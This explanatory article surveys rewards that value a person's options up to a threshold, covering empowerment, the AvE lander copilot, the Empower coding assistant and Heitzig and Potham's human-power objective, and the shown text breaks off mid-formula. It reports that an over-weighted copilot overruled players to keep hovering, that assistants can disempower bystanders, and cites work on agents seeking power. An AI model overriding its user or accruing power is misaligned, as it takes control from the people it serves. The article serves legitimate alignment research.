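# Saturating option value: AI assistants that stop valuing a person's extra options once enough are kept

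## How a person's options are measured, and why an AI would protect them

Saturating option value is a way of rewarding an AI assistant for the options a person has. An option is an outcome the person could bring about if they chose to. A reward, in machine learning, is the score that a program adjusts its behaviour to increase. Here the reward rises as the person gains options, up to a level that counts as enough, then stays flat or nearly flat.

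### Helping without guessing the goal

In most research on assistants, the assistant estimates a person's goal from their actions and then helps with it. The estimate can be wrong because the person does not act as the assistant's model predicts, or because their true goal is not among the candidates the assistant considers.

A robot rewarded for giving a person more options doesn't have to guess which one they want. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a robot that controls four doors. The person wants to go through door C. If the robot guesses wrong and opens only B, the person is stuck. A robot rewarded for options opens both B and C. It gains nothing by opening A, which is too small for the person, or D, which leads to the same place as C, because the reward counts only the distinct places this person can reach.

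The same researchers compared the two approaches in a simulated grid where heavy blocks surrounded a simulated person on all four sides and an assistant could move the blocks. An assistant that guessed the person's goal succeeded every time, in 2.57 steps on average, when it had two candidate goals and one was right. Its success rate fell to 55% when neither candidate was right, and to 50% when every square was a candidate. It typically failed by pushing a block onto the goal. The person then stood waiting beside the block, which gave the assistant no further clue. An assistant that increased the person's options succeeded every time but took 4.8 steps, so guessing is better if the list of goals is short and correct.

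There is also a theoretical argument that having options helps people achieve their goals. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) proves that an assistant that maximizes a person's influence over the future, and looks far enough ahead, guarantees a minimum level of the reward they can expect, averaged over everything they might want. The theorem assumes that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all the states of the world. People's real goals cluster, sometimes on states that leave them few further options.

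### Empowerment and the bit

Counting open doors works as long as every door opens every time. For the general case researchers use empowerment, which is how much a person's actions can influence what happens. In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, defined it by treating the world as a communication channel, like a telephone line. A sequence of actions goes in at one end. The state that the agent perceives some steps later comes out at the other. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, the most information that the later state can carry about the actions:

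empowerment = max over p(A) of I(A; S) = max over p(A) of [ H(S) − H(S | A) ]

Here A is the sequence of actions, S is the later state, and p(A) is a way of choosing actions at random. I(A; S) is the mutual information, the average amount that S reveals about A. H(S) is the uncertainty about the later state before the actions are known, which is large when the actions can lead to many different states. H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the actions are known, which is large when the actions have unreliable effects. The random choice is used only for measurement, and nobody has to act that way.

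If every action has one certain result, the second term is zero. The first term is at most log2 N, where N is the number of reachable outcomes, and it reaches that maximum when all N are equally likely. They can always be made equally likely by picking one route to each outcome and choosing among those routes with equal probability. So N options reachable with certainty give log2 N bits. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, give this result for worlds without chance, and *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) repeats the proof. Each doubling of the options adds exactly one bit, so a single unavoidable outcome gives 0 bits, two options give 1, and 1,024 give 10.

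Capacity is lower when actions are unreliable. If each of two buttons produces its own result nine times in ten and the other button's result the tenth time, there are still two possible outcomes, but the capacity drops from 1 bit to about 0.53.

In the 2005 paper's example, an agent on an endless square grid can step in four directions or stay put. It can be in any of 5 cells after one step, 13 after two, and 61 after five, which gives an empowerment of 5.93 bits for five steps. An immovable box nearby blocks some cells and lowers the five-step figure to as little as 5.86 bits, or about 58 cells. A box that the agent can push raises it to as much as 7.79 bits, or about 220 distinct results, because the same 61 cells now combine with different positions of the box. That gain disappears if the agent cannot perceive the box. What counts as an option therefore depends on which differences the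 designer includes in the measure and how many steps ahead it covers.

*Empowerment*, a companion paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv from the same year, considers animals and robots that each look after their own options. Sugar gives a bacterium more options, as status does for a chimpanzee and money for a person. In assistance, a machine optimizes options that belong to a person, which raises the question of whose options count. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) gives examples in which an assistant trained to empower its user leaves a bystander with almost no influence over what happens.

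### Maximizers, satisficers and another "option value"

An assistant rarely knows exactly what its plan will lead to, so it needs a way to score plans with uncertain results. It usually uses expected value, which is the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability. If a plan leaves a person 16 options half the time and 4 options the other half, the expected number of options is 10.

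A maximizer is an agent that picks the plan with the highest expected value of its objective, however small its lead over the next best. A satisficer accepts a plan that is good enough. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the word to the study of decisions in 1956, when he argued that organisms generally do well enough to get by rather than optimize. Someone who sells a car to the first buyer offering £5,000, even if a better offer might come the next day, is satisficing. One precise version is the expectation satisficer, which accepts any plan whose expected value reaches a target.

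An assistant may still search for the plan with the highest total score after one part of that score stops growing, so a reward that levels off does not make it a satisficer.

Economists use "option value" for something else, the value of delaying a choice that cannot be undone. Suppose a town can flood a valley for a reservoir now or next year, and by next year it will know how much water it needs. The option value is what the town gains by being able to wait and act on that information. It depends on what the valley and the water are worth and on how likely the information is to change the decision. If no information is coming, it is zero. Empowerment can be measured without these estimates and without knowing what the person wants, but it therefore gives the same number of bits to eight good careers as to eight distinguishable ways of going bankrupt.

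### A copilot that would not land

Assistance via Empowerment, the method that Du and colleagues published in 2020, was by their account the first to use empowerment to help real users. It adds the person's empowerment to whatever else the assistant is for:

total reward = task reward + λ × the person's empowerment

The weight λ sets how much a bit of empowerment counts relative to the task. The second term has no cap, so more empowerment always means more reward.

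The researchers tested this on *Lunar Lander*, a video game in which the player steers a craft with three thrusters and must land it between two flags. Most people find it very hard. A software copilot shared the controls. It was rewarded for landing successfully at the right spot but could not see where that spot was, and had to infer it from only the player's last 20 inputs. Computing true empowerment was too slow for live play, so the researchers used a proxy. From each state, the program simulated ten random flights and measured how spread out their end points were. The experiment is therefore evidence about a rough proxy for empowerment.

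Twenty people played 50 rounds with each of two copilots, one trained with the empowerment term and one without, and were not told how they differed. Du and colleagues recorded successful landings in 17% of rounds with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the empowerment copilot (p < 0.0001). Players found that the empowerment copilot made parts of the task easier. They also rated their control over the craft higher with it, 4.7 against 3.6 on a seven-point scale, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of questions asked. Their comments suggest that the copilot slowed and steadied the craft while they navigated.

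The benefit depended on the weight. The researchers had tried values from 0.00001 to 10 with simulated pilots and settled on 0.001. They report that when the weight was too high, the copilot usually overruled the player and kept the craft hovering.

This behavior follows from the formula, because a craft hovering steadily can still go almost anywhere, and landing takes away those options. Many other things people want to do also reduce their options, such as signing a lease or crawling to the end of a tunnel. One objection is that the program looked only a short way ahead. In a game with limited fuel, a craft that never lands will crash and have no options left, so a copilot that looked further ahead would land. That is right about the fuel, but such a copilot would land only to have more options later, and it would still work against a player who wanted to land and stay landed.

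### A coding assistant that stops early

The second assistant writes code. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) addresses a common problem: a language model suggests a long block of code, and the programmer accepts it and then spends time fixing the part based on a wrong assumption. The paper's method, Empower, trains the model to stop before that part.

One method for training coding assistants uses a variant called effective empowerment, which measures the influence of the actions a person tends to take rather than the best possible ones. When a programmer types something entirely predictable, the keystrokes carry almost no information about how the program will turn out, so the programmer's influence is low. The assistant should type that text itself and hand control back to the programmer when a real decision comes up. In training, the method cuts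 an existing human-written program at a random point and has a language model estimate how likely each possible continuation is. It then keeps the longest stretch of the original text whose total improbability, −log p, stays below a threshold η. The assistant learns to suggest only that stretch, without needing human ratings.

This η limits the length of a suggestion. It is unrelated to how many options are enough for the programmer, and the method's underlying objective has no such threshold.

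In simulations, a larger language model took the programmer's place on 554 competition problems. Working with an assistant built on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, it solved 17.6% of problems when the assistant had Empower training and 7.0% with the best alternative. The study with people had 18 participants. Each worked on one of two short Python problems, alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order and without knowing which was which. One assistant had Empower training, and the other was the same Llama model without it, limited to 20 tokens (word fragments) per suggestion.

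| | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Participants who found its suggestions more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion, in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The abstract's "31% higher acceptance rate" is the ratio of 8.08% to 6.18%. Participants rejected more than 90% of the suggestions from each assistant. Because Empower made fewer suggestions, they accepted somewhat fewer from it in total (about 17 per participant against 21, estimated from the averages). The 78% preference is 14 of 18 people. Ellis and colleagues report p = 0.015 for this result, which matches a one-sided test; a two-sided test would give about 0.03. The difference in relevance was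 not significant. The listing of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, includes the 78% and 31% figures but omits two others from the preprint's abstract, 38% fewer suggestions and an average gain of 192% in the simulated success rate.

The study is decent evidence that programmers like an assistant that interrupts less and stops sooner, but weaker evidence about options, because nobody measured whether the participants had more of them. The study also didn't test the assistant in a situation like the lander's, where the person wants to finish and finishing uses up options.

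### A reward that stops at enough

Measuring options in bits makes each extra option count for less. Going from 512 options to 1,024 adds one bit, the same as going from 2 to 4. But the number of bits has no upper limit, so an assistant with a large enough weight on empowerment will keep giving up progress on the person's task to double their options again. Du and colleagues dealt with this by searching for a weight that worked in one game.

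The alternative is to change what the weight multiplies. The designer picks a threshold c and lets the reward for options grow only until the person has that much. The simplest version is a hard cap, min(bits, c), which is flat above the threshold. Other versions keep rising but never pass a fixed limit, as −1/N does. The capped quantity need not be empowerment. Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham start from the goals a person could attain. With a hard cap at 5 bits, an assistant gets no extra reward for raising a person from 32 options to 64, but it still loses one bit of reward if it lets them fall to 16. For the lander, the incentive to hover disappears only if a craft on the ground still leaves its pilot with at least c bits.

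## Why the value of extra options might level off

A reward that stops growing at a threshold makes sense only if options beyond that threshold are worth little to the person, as they are in a simple model of choice.

### The best of N options

Suppose a person has N options and will take the one they like most. The assistant does not know what each option is worth to them, so it treats the values as independent random numbers, spread evenly between 0 (useless) and 1 (perfect). The best option is worth at most x only if all N options are. Each has probability x of that, so together they have probability x^N. The average of a quantity between 0 and 1 is the area under the curve that gives its probability of exceeding x:

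expected best = ∫ from 0 to 1 of (1 − x^N) dx = 1 − 1/(N + 1) = N/(N + 1)

One option is worth 1/2 on average, the best of two is worth 2/3, and the best of nine is worth 9/10. The Nth option raises the expected best by

N/(N + 1) − (N − 1)/N = 1/(N(N + 1))

The second option therefore adds 0.167, the tenth about 0.009 and the hundredth about 0.0001. All the options after the ninth, however many there are, add less than 0.1 in total.

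*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines an agent's power in a similar way, as the average of the best results it could achieve across many possible goals. The paper is about AI agents that keep their own options open, but the definition fits anyone who makes choices. In one example, with values again spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent at a dead end has power 1/2. An agent that can either stay where it is or move to a second place and stay there has power 2/3. If the agent can visit the second place only every other step, its power falls to about 7/12 when it gives the distant future almost as much weight as the present, because an option is worth less if it can't be kept.

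The formula N/(N + 1) also depends on the person being able to tell which option is best. Someone who picks at random gets 1/2 on average, however many options there are. The formula ignores the effort of choosing, although too many choices can overwhelm a person. It also treats the options' values as independent, whereas twenty nearly identical flats are worth little more than one. Dependence can also make a set of options more valuable. An umbrella and a sun hat are worth more together than two unrelated items, because one is useful when the other isn't.

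### What happens when values have no upper limit

The formula levels off at 1 because no option can be worth more than 1. Suppose instead that values follow an exponential distribution with average m. There is then no upper limit, but high values get rarer at a constant rate: each further step up the scale divides the probability by the same factor. The expected best is the area under a similar curve, and substituting u = 1 − e^(−x/m) turns it into a sum:

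expected best = m × ∫ from 0 to 1 of (1 − u^N)/(1 − u) du = m × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/N)

If the values of a person's options are independent draws from an exponential distribution with mean m, the expected value of the best of N options is close to m × (ln N + 0.577) for large N. The Nth option adds m/N, so the tenth adds a tenth as much as the first. Each doubling of the options adds about 0.69m, and this growth never levels off. Each doubling also adds one bit, so a designer who rewards bits without a limit is in effect treating the values of a person's options as exponentially distributed.

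Values can also have a heavy tail, meaning that very high values are rare but much more common than in the exponential case. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, often used to model wealth, where the probability of exceeding x is proportional to x^(−α). A smaller α makes the tail heavier. *Impact of Rankings and Personalized Recommendations in Marketplaces* (2025) proves that the expected best of N such values grows in proportion to N^(1/α) when N is large. With α = 2, having four times as many options about doubles the expected best value. The result requires α to be greater than 1, because otherwise the expected value of even one option is infinite, as *Fighting Bandits with a New Kind of Smoothness* (2015) notes.

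The following table gives the expected best for all three distributions, scaled so that a single option is worth 0.5 on average in each.

| Number of options | Uniform | Exponential | Pareto, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 1.04 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 1.36 | 1.27 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 1.69 | 1.79 |
| 1,024 | 0.999 | 3.75 | 14.18 |

The Pareto column starts below the exponential one because most Pareto values are small, and the rare large ones appear only among many options. A designer who studied only people choosing from eight or fewer options could easily miss how much value the next thousand would add.

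The difference is also large for someone who already has a good option. *Sequential Search with Planning* (2026), a paper on how people search through options, compares the expected gain from one more option under exponential and Pareto distributions with the same average. The gains are equal when the person has nothing yet, but the Pareto gain is larger when they already have something very good. With the distributions in the table, a person whose best option is worth 4 can expect one more option to add about 0.0002 under the exponential distribution and 0.016 under the Pareto, roughly ninety times as much.

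Now suppose that each extra option also makes the person worse off by 0.01 in some other way, such as by delaying their task. Adding options is worthwhile up to the 9th if values are uniform, the 50th if they are exponential and about the 490th if they are Pareto, even though the average option is equally good in all three cases. Setting a threshold therefore involves an assumption about how much options are worth, especially the rare best ones. *Extreme Values* (2024), a set of notes on probability, explains that the upper tail of a distribution determines which of three limiting patterns the best of many independent values follows. This is awkward for designers, because they have the least data about exceptional options.

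If the options are independent and equally promising, each new one adds less on average than the one before, whatever the distribution of their values, because it has to beat the best option so far, which can only improve as options are added. The average value of the best option has a ceiling only if the options' values have one. Turner and colleagues assume that values are bounded, which ensures that their averages exist. They prove that an agent's power cannot exceed the expected value of the best state in its world. They also point out that power depends on the distribution of goals. For example, if every goal is to reach the dead end, the dead end has the most power.

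Even when the value of extra options has a ceiling, it may not start to level off until there are very many of them. Suppose a patient needs a bone-marrow donor, each volunteer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching, and only a match is worth anything. The first volunteer adds 0.001 to the chance of a match, and the tenth adds 0.00099. With 1,000 volunteers, the chance is only 0.63. The value of the options to the patient can never exceed 1, but an assistant that stopped valuing extra volunteers after 32 would stop far too early.

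### A limited number of goals

Extra options can also stop mattering because a person has only so many goals. If they might want any of eight things and can already get any of them with certainty, another option does not help them get anything more.

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, study a quantity with this kind of ceiling. Goal revelation is how much an observer could learn about which goal a person was pursuing by watching what happens. It can't exceed log2 of the number of candidate goals, so eight goals give at most 3 bits, however rich the person's surroundings are. Empowerment, which ignores goals, has no such limit.

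Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that an assistant that maximizes empowerment can therefore choose badly. Suppose it must give a person one of two control panels. One has a button for each of the person's eight goals, which gives 3 bits of empowerment. The other sets a lamp to any of 1,024 shades that the person doesn't care about, which gives 10 bits, so the assistant chooses the lamp. The researchers also compared empowerment, goal revelation and a measure of how well the person could attain their goals in simulations of random one-step environments, excluding extreme cases like this one. The three scores were correlated, but they agreed on the best state only about half the time.

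Goal revelation would be a poor reward because it can stay high when the person gets nothing they want. If somebody rewired the first panel so that every button produced the wrong result, an observer who knew the wiring would learn just as much about the person's goals, but the person would attain none of them, so the ceiling that matters to the person is the one on the goals they can attain.

Unlike the uniform model, in which N/(N + 1) always rises a little, this argument supports a reward that is exactly flat. But like guessing a person's goal, it works only if the list of goals is complete. The weakness is milder here because the assistant still protects a range of options, some of which may happen to serve a goal missing from the list.

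### Enough as an ethical idea

Some philosophers hold that what matters morally is having enough, without claiming that having more is worthless. In "Equality as a Moral Ideal" (1987), Harry Frankfurt argued that it doesn't matter morally whether people have equal amounts of money, as long as each has enough. Most of his opponents agree that it is important for everyone to have enough. But egalitarians reject his further claim that once everyone has enough, it makes no moral difference who has more. So do prioritarians, who hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, at every level of wealth.

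If we treat options like money, a hard cap on the reward for them depends on Frankfurt's second claim. A prioritarian would prefer a reward that keeps rising by smaller and smaller amounts.

Frankfurt's view also does not support a single threshold for all users. In *Is Harry Frankfurt's “Doctrine of Sufficiency” Sufficient?*, Chung (2016) describes Frankfurt's "enough" as a standard of reasonable contentment that involves no comparison with other people and can vary from person to person. A retired couple who are happy in their village may need few options, while a student who has not chosen a career may need many. To set a threshold for each of them, an assistant would have to estimate something about what they want. Designers turned to options partly to avoid such estimates, although roughly judging how much freedom someone needs may be easier than guessing their goal.

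Michael Slote made a related argument in the 1980s. Consequentialists usually say people ought to do whatever has the best consequences, but Slote argued that an act is right if its consequences are good enough. In one of his examples, a person who has had a good lunch turns down a snack they would enjoy, because they are fine as they are. Most philosophers have rejected the theory, mainly because, as Slater writes in *Satisficing consequentialism still doesn't satisfy*, it permits needlessly bad choices.

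"Good enough" can mean a fixed level, such as 5 bits, or a fixed share of the best available, such as 80% of the largest possible number of options. A fixed level suits the purpose of a cap better. With a share, the target would rise every time the assistant discovered a way to add more options, and the assistant might never finish. A share can also be too lenient. If the best possible plan leaves a person five options, a plan that leaves four meets the 80% target, even when the missing option is the one the person needs.

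Slote's example doesn't fully apply to assistants, because the person who turns down the snack is deciding for themselves. An assistant that stops valuing a person's extra options once it has kept enough is more like a host who decides the guests have eaten enough and leaves the snacks in the kitchen. The host's choice is easier to defend if the guests can still ask for the snacks.

No one knows what the person will want later. Suppose they will want one of 1,000 equally likely things, and each option provides a different one. With N options, their chance of having the right one is N/1,000, so the 500th option adds as much value as the first. At a threshold of 32 options, the chance is 3.2%. On these assumptions, the value of extra options doesn't level off until the person has all 1,000.

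Two facts make this problem less severe. Many options, such as savings, good health and a driving licence, serve more than one goal. And an assistant that can reopen an option when the person asks has less reason to keep it open in advance. Neither fact helps much with specialized options that can't be recovered once lost, such as the chance to record a dying relative's memories. A designer therefore has a better case for capping the reward for options the assistant can restore than for those it can't.

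### Four shapes for the reward

These arguments lead to different reward functions. The table compares four of them for a person who can reach N options with certainty.

| Reward for options | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 | Concave? | Bounded? | Flat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits, log2 N | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Yes | No | No |
| Hard cap, min(bits, 2) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Yes | Yes | From 4 options |
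| Ceiling curve, −1/N | −1 | −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.125 | −0.0625 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Step at 4 options | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No | Yes | From 4 options, and also below 4 |

A function is concave here if each further option adds no more value than the one before. It is bounded if it never exceeds a fixed limit, and flat from a certain point if options beyond that point add nothing.

It is easy to confuse these properties, because "diminishing returns" could describe any of the first three rows. Bits are concave but not bounded.

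The ceiling curve is bounded above by 0. If a person has N options, all further options combined can add at most 1/N in value. At 32 options this limit is about 0.03, whereas going from one option to two adds 0.5. The curve is nearly flat by then, though it still rises slightly with each added option.

The step function is bounded but not concave. The second and third options add nothing, and the fourth adds the entire reward. An assistant with this reward function loses no reward by cutting a person's options from three to one. If four options are out of reach, it has no reason to protect the ones the person still has. A hard cap avoids this problem because its reward rises with each option up to the threshold.

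The models of value match some of these shapes closely. Exponential values give a curve shaped like the bits curve once N is large. Uniform values give the ceiling curve exactly if one of the N options is always worthless, such as doing nothing. The best of the other N − 1 options then has an expected value of (N − 1)/N, or 1 − 1/N. The constant 1 doesn't change the assistant's choices as long as the assistant can't affect how many people or moments count towards its total. A hard cap needs a different justification, such as a complete list of goals or Frankfurt's second claim.

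### When the shape makes no difference

If only the number of options matters and outcomes are certain, a maximizer makes the same choice under any strictly increasing function f, meaning one that always gives more options a higher value. If plan A leaves a person N_A options and plan B leaves N_B, the maximizer picks A whenever N_A > N_B, whichever such function it uses.

- If N_A > N_B, then f(N_A) > f(N_B).
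- If N_A = N_B, then f(N_A) = f(N_B).
- If N_A < N_B, then f(N_A) < f(N_B).

If f strictly increases with the number of options N, as bits and −1/N both do, it ranks any two plans in the same order as the raw count does. An assistant that maximizes only −1/N will therefore choose a plan that leaves 1,000,001 options over one that leaves 1,000,000, although its reward rises by only about 0.000000000001. In a trained system, random errors might hide such a small difference, but then the errors would determine which plan it chose.

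*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* mentions an earlier assistant that maximizes the number of choices available to another agent. In a world without chance, changing that assistant's reward from the number of choices, N, to −1/N would not change which plan it prefers. This does not hold for empowerment when actions are unreliable, because two people with the same number of possible outcomes can then have different amounts of empowerment, measured in bits.

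The shape of the curve matters when the assistant has something else to gain. Suppose it could raise a person from 16 options to 32 by giving up 0.1 in task reward, and the weight on options is 1. If options are valued in bits, the gain is 1, so the assistant adds the options. If N options are valued at −1/N, the gain is only about 0.03, so it does the task instead. With a hard cap at 2 bits, the gain is zero, so it also does the task.

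Curvature also affects how the assistant treats risk. Imagine that one plan leaves a person 4 options for certain, and another leaves 16 or 1 with equal probability. If the assistant scores each possible result and then takes the average, the functions disagree:

| Reward for options | 4 options for certain | 16 or 1, equally likely | Preferred plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw count | 4 | 8.5 | The gamble |
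| Bits | 2 | 2 | Neither |
| Hard cap at 2 bits | 2 | 1 | The certain plan |
| Ceiling curve, −1/N | −0.25 | −0.53 | The certain plan |
| Step at 4 options | 1 | 0.5 | The certain plan |

If one plan is at least as likely as another to leave two or more options, three or more, and so on for every number, then no function in the table ranks it lower. Two functions can therefore rank the plans in opposite orders only when each plan has the higher chance for some of these numbers.

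The same arithmetic applies to an assistant that serves several people, with two people taking the place of the two equally likely results. If the choice is between one person having 16 options and the other 1, or both having 4, an assistant that adds up raw counts prefers the unequal split, one that adds up bits is indifferent, and one that adds up −1/N prefers the equal split. The arithmetic also applies to one person over time, with 16 options today and 1 tomorrow compared with 4 on both days. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) describes Heitzig and Potham's objective as combining a person's power over different goals, then the power of different people, then different times and possible futures. The shape of the function can change the result at each stage.

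A hard cap differs from the other concave curves even when options are all that count and outcomes are certain. The first line of the proof fails because a capped curve is not strictly increasing, so N_A can be larger than N_B while both plans get the same reward. With a cap at 2 bits, plans that leave 4, 16 or a million options are tied. If there is also a task reward, any difference in it breaks the tie, however small. Otherwise, the assistant has no reason to prefer one of these plans over another. The cap removes the incentive to keep adding options, but it also lets the assistant reduce a person's options from a million to four without penalty.

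## A bounded measure of human power: Heitzig and Potham's design

A reward shaped like −1/N can also follow from assumptions about fairness between people. Heitzig and Potham (2025) design an objective for an AI assistant to look after the power of everyone it affects, in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. They define power as the ability to attain many different goals. A revised version, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derives most of the formulas from axioms, requirements that their measure of power must meet in every situation.

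In both papers, the assistant's only objective is human power, with no task reward. The researchers designed it this way to explore whether an assistant that never learns what people want could be useful as well as safe.

### From possible goals to bits

The design starts from a list of goals a person might have. A goal is a set of states of the world that would count as success, such as all the states in which the person is at home. For each goal, the assistant estimates how likely the person would be to attain it if they tried. The estimate takes into account the person's habits and mistakes, what other people do, and what the assistant will do.

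The result is the person's capability for that goal, written C. If they have already attained the goal, C is 1. Otherwise it is

C = γ × the expected value of C one step later

where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later success count for less. With γ = 0.99, a goal that the person is certain to reach in ten steps has C = 0.90, and one that they have an even chance of reaching in ten steps has C = 0.45.

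The person's individual power, I, combines these capabilities into a number of bits:

I = log2 of the sum, over all possible goals, of C^ζ

The exponent ζ (zeta) must be greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. If a person can attain any of N goals with certainty and without delay, I is log2 N, the same as channel-capacity empowerment. Squaring the capabilities (ζ = 2) makes unreliable options count for less. For three goals with capabilities of 1, 0.9 and 0.5, the squares add up to 1 + 0.81 + 0.25 = 2.06, about the same as for two certain goals. If someone must pick one of two coin tosses, with four different results between them, they can attain each result with probability 1/2, so the sum is 4 × (1/2)² = 1, which gives 0 bits, as if there were only one possible result.

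*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* proves that seven axioms leave only this formula, apart from the choice of ζ and of the unit. Four of them make the measure a sum over goals, in which the labels of the goals don't matter and a goal the person can't attain adds nothing. The other three settle the shape:

- Reliability preference: shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power. This makes the contribution of each goal curve upward as C rises.
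- Delay invariance: if every goal becomes harder by the same factor, the ranking of situations stays the same. This makes the contribution a power of C.
- Composition additivity: if a person's life splits into two independent parts, their bits add up. Four possible careers and eight possible towns make 32 combinations, and 2 bits plus 3 bits is 5 bits. This makes the outer function a logarithm.

The axioms for C itself are less restrictive. They allow a whole family of formulas, and Heitzig and Potham say they chose the simplest.

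### Why each person's term has a ceiling

To combine several people, the 2026 paper adds up one term per person and takes another logarithm:

P = −log2 of the sum, over all people, of 2^(−ξI)

An assistant that raises P raises the sum of the terms −2^(−ξI). Each term is a ceiling curve that approaches zero as I grows. The parameter ξ (xi) sets how strongly the measure favours people with little power. When ξ = 1 and outcomes are certain, 2^(−I) equals 1/N, so a person's term is −1/N.

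Several of the axioms again make the measure a sum. Delay invariance then leaves three possible terms for a person with N options: N^ξ, log N, or −N^(−ξ). Only −N^(−ξ) has a ceiling. Heitzig and Potham select it with either of two further axioms. Inequality aversion requires P to rise when power moves from a more powerful person to a less powerful one. Limited trade-off requires that some losses to one person be too large for any gain to an equally powerful person to offset. Another of their axioms, disempowerment focus, already rules out the other two terms without either of these. It requires that adding an all-powerful person to the population leave P unchanged, which is possible only if that person's term is zero.

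The ceiling therefore comes from views about how power should be shared, not from any claim that a person with a thousand options has little use for more. These axioms do not justify a ceiling for an assistant built for a single user, with nobody else to protect.

The term also has no lower bound. Suppose one of eight equally likely outcomes will happen at random, and the person can't influence which. With ζ = 2, the sum over goals is 8 × (1/8)² = 1/8, so the person has −3 bits and their term is −8. If the assistant makes one of the outcomes certain, the term rises by 7 to −1, although the person still has no choice. Giving them any number of options after that would raise it by at most 1. Heitzig and Potham want the assistant to reduce uncertainty, but a person might well prefer a random outcome to one the assistant has fixed for them.

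### How well the design protects a last choice

In 2025, Heitzig and Potham set ξ = 1 so that the assistant would not take away a person's last binary choice for somebody else's benefit. Reducing a person's options from two to one lowers their term from −0.5 to −1, a loss of 0.5. Another person with two options can gain at most 0.5, and only by becoming all-powerful, so no gain to that one person makes up for the loss.

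In the 2026 paper's general result, no gain to k others who start at 1 bit can offset one person's drop from 1 bit to 0, as long as k is at most 2^ξ − 1. That limit is one other person when ξ = 1, three when ξ = 2, and seven when ξ = 3.

The researchers concede that such strong aversion to inequality may seem extreme, but defend it on the grounds that everyone has certain minimal rights. At ξ = 1, however, the protection is weak in a population of any size. Raising two other people from two options to five gains 2 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.6, which outweighs the loss of 0.5. Raising 1,000 people from 1,000 options each to 2,500 also gains 0.6. Protecting one person's last choice against gains to eight billion others who start at 1 bit would require a ξ of about 33, and the measure would then depend almost entirely on the people with the least power.

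For people who already have many options, the trade-offs are milder. With ξ = 1, if the assistant takes one option from someone who has 100, it can make up for this by giving two to another person who has 100, or five to someone who has 200.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* tests the simpler method of adding up several people's empowerment in bits. The researchers took 106 simulated layouts in which an assistant that served only its user had reduced a bystander's influence. Rewarding the assistant for the sum raised the bystander's influence in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest, and the user collected less reward. But an assistant rewarded for the sum would cut a bystander from 512 options to 1, a loss of 9 bits, if this raised its user from 2 to 2,048, a gain of 10. With −1/N terms, which the study did not test, the gain would be about 0.5 and the loss about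 1, so the assistant would leave the bystander alone.

### Where the measure levels off

The assistant's actual objective covers the future as well. The 2026 version of it, L, is

L = −log2 of the expected value of (the sum over all moments of γ^t × 2^(−ηP))^ρ

Here t is the number of steps until each moment, η (eta) sets how strongly the measure penalizes uneven power over time, and ρ (rho) sets how strongly it penalizes uncertainty. With one person, one moment and no uncertainty about outcomes, each sum has only one term. The logarithm then undoes the exponential, and L is ξηρ × log2 N. This has no ceiling, and going from 1,024 options to 2,048 counts as much as going from 1 to 2.

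The following table shows how much different changes are worth in a one-step choice, with all three parameters equal to 1.

| Change | Gain in the sum of −1/N terms | Gain in L, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone, from 1 option to 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| One person alone, from 1,024 to 2,048 | 0.0005 | 1 |
| One of two people, from 1 to 2, while the other has 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| One of two people, from 1,024 to 2,048, while the other has 1 | 0.0005 | 0.0007 |
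| Both of two people, from 1,024 to 2,048 | 0.001 | 1 |

In L, a person's extra options lose their value only when somebody else has far fewer, or when the same person has far fewer at another time. For example, if a person will have only one option tomorrow, doubling the 1,024 they have today is worth almost nothing. But if the assistant can double everyone's options at every moment, L rises by the same amount however many they already have. The measure has no absolute threshold at which people have enough options, because composition additivity requires the measure for a single person to add up across independent parts of life, as bits do.

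The 2025 version has no outer logarithm. Its reward for each moment is −(the sum of N^(−ξ))^η, which levels off for one person, but the assistant's choices don't reflect this. Heitzig and Potham use soft maximization, in which better plans are more likely but not certain to be chosen, and their rule depends on the ratio between two plans' scores. That ratio is the same for 2,048 options against 1,024 as for 2 against 1. With the settings from their experiment, the odds in favour of the larger number are about 45 to 1 in both cases.

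A designer who wants this measure to level off when combined with another reward should therefore use the sum of −1/N terms, or −2^(−ηP), which Heitzig and Potham suggest as a reward for training. Adding L instead would bring back an unbounded reward measured in bits.

### Large menus and human mistakes

One feature of the design does limit how many options an assistant offers a single person, but the limit comes from the person's mistakes. Suppose the assistant can offer a menu of any size k, and each item serves a different goal. The person is e^β times as likely to choose the item they want as any other single item, so a larger β (beta) means a more reliable person. Their chance of choosing correctly is

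e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

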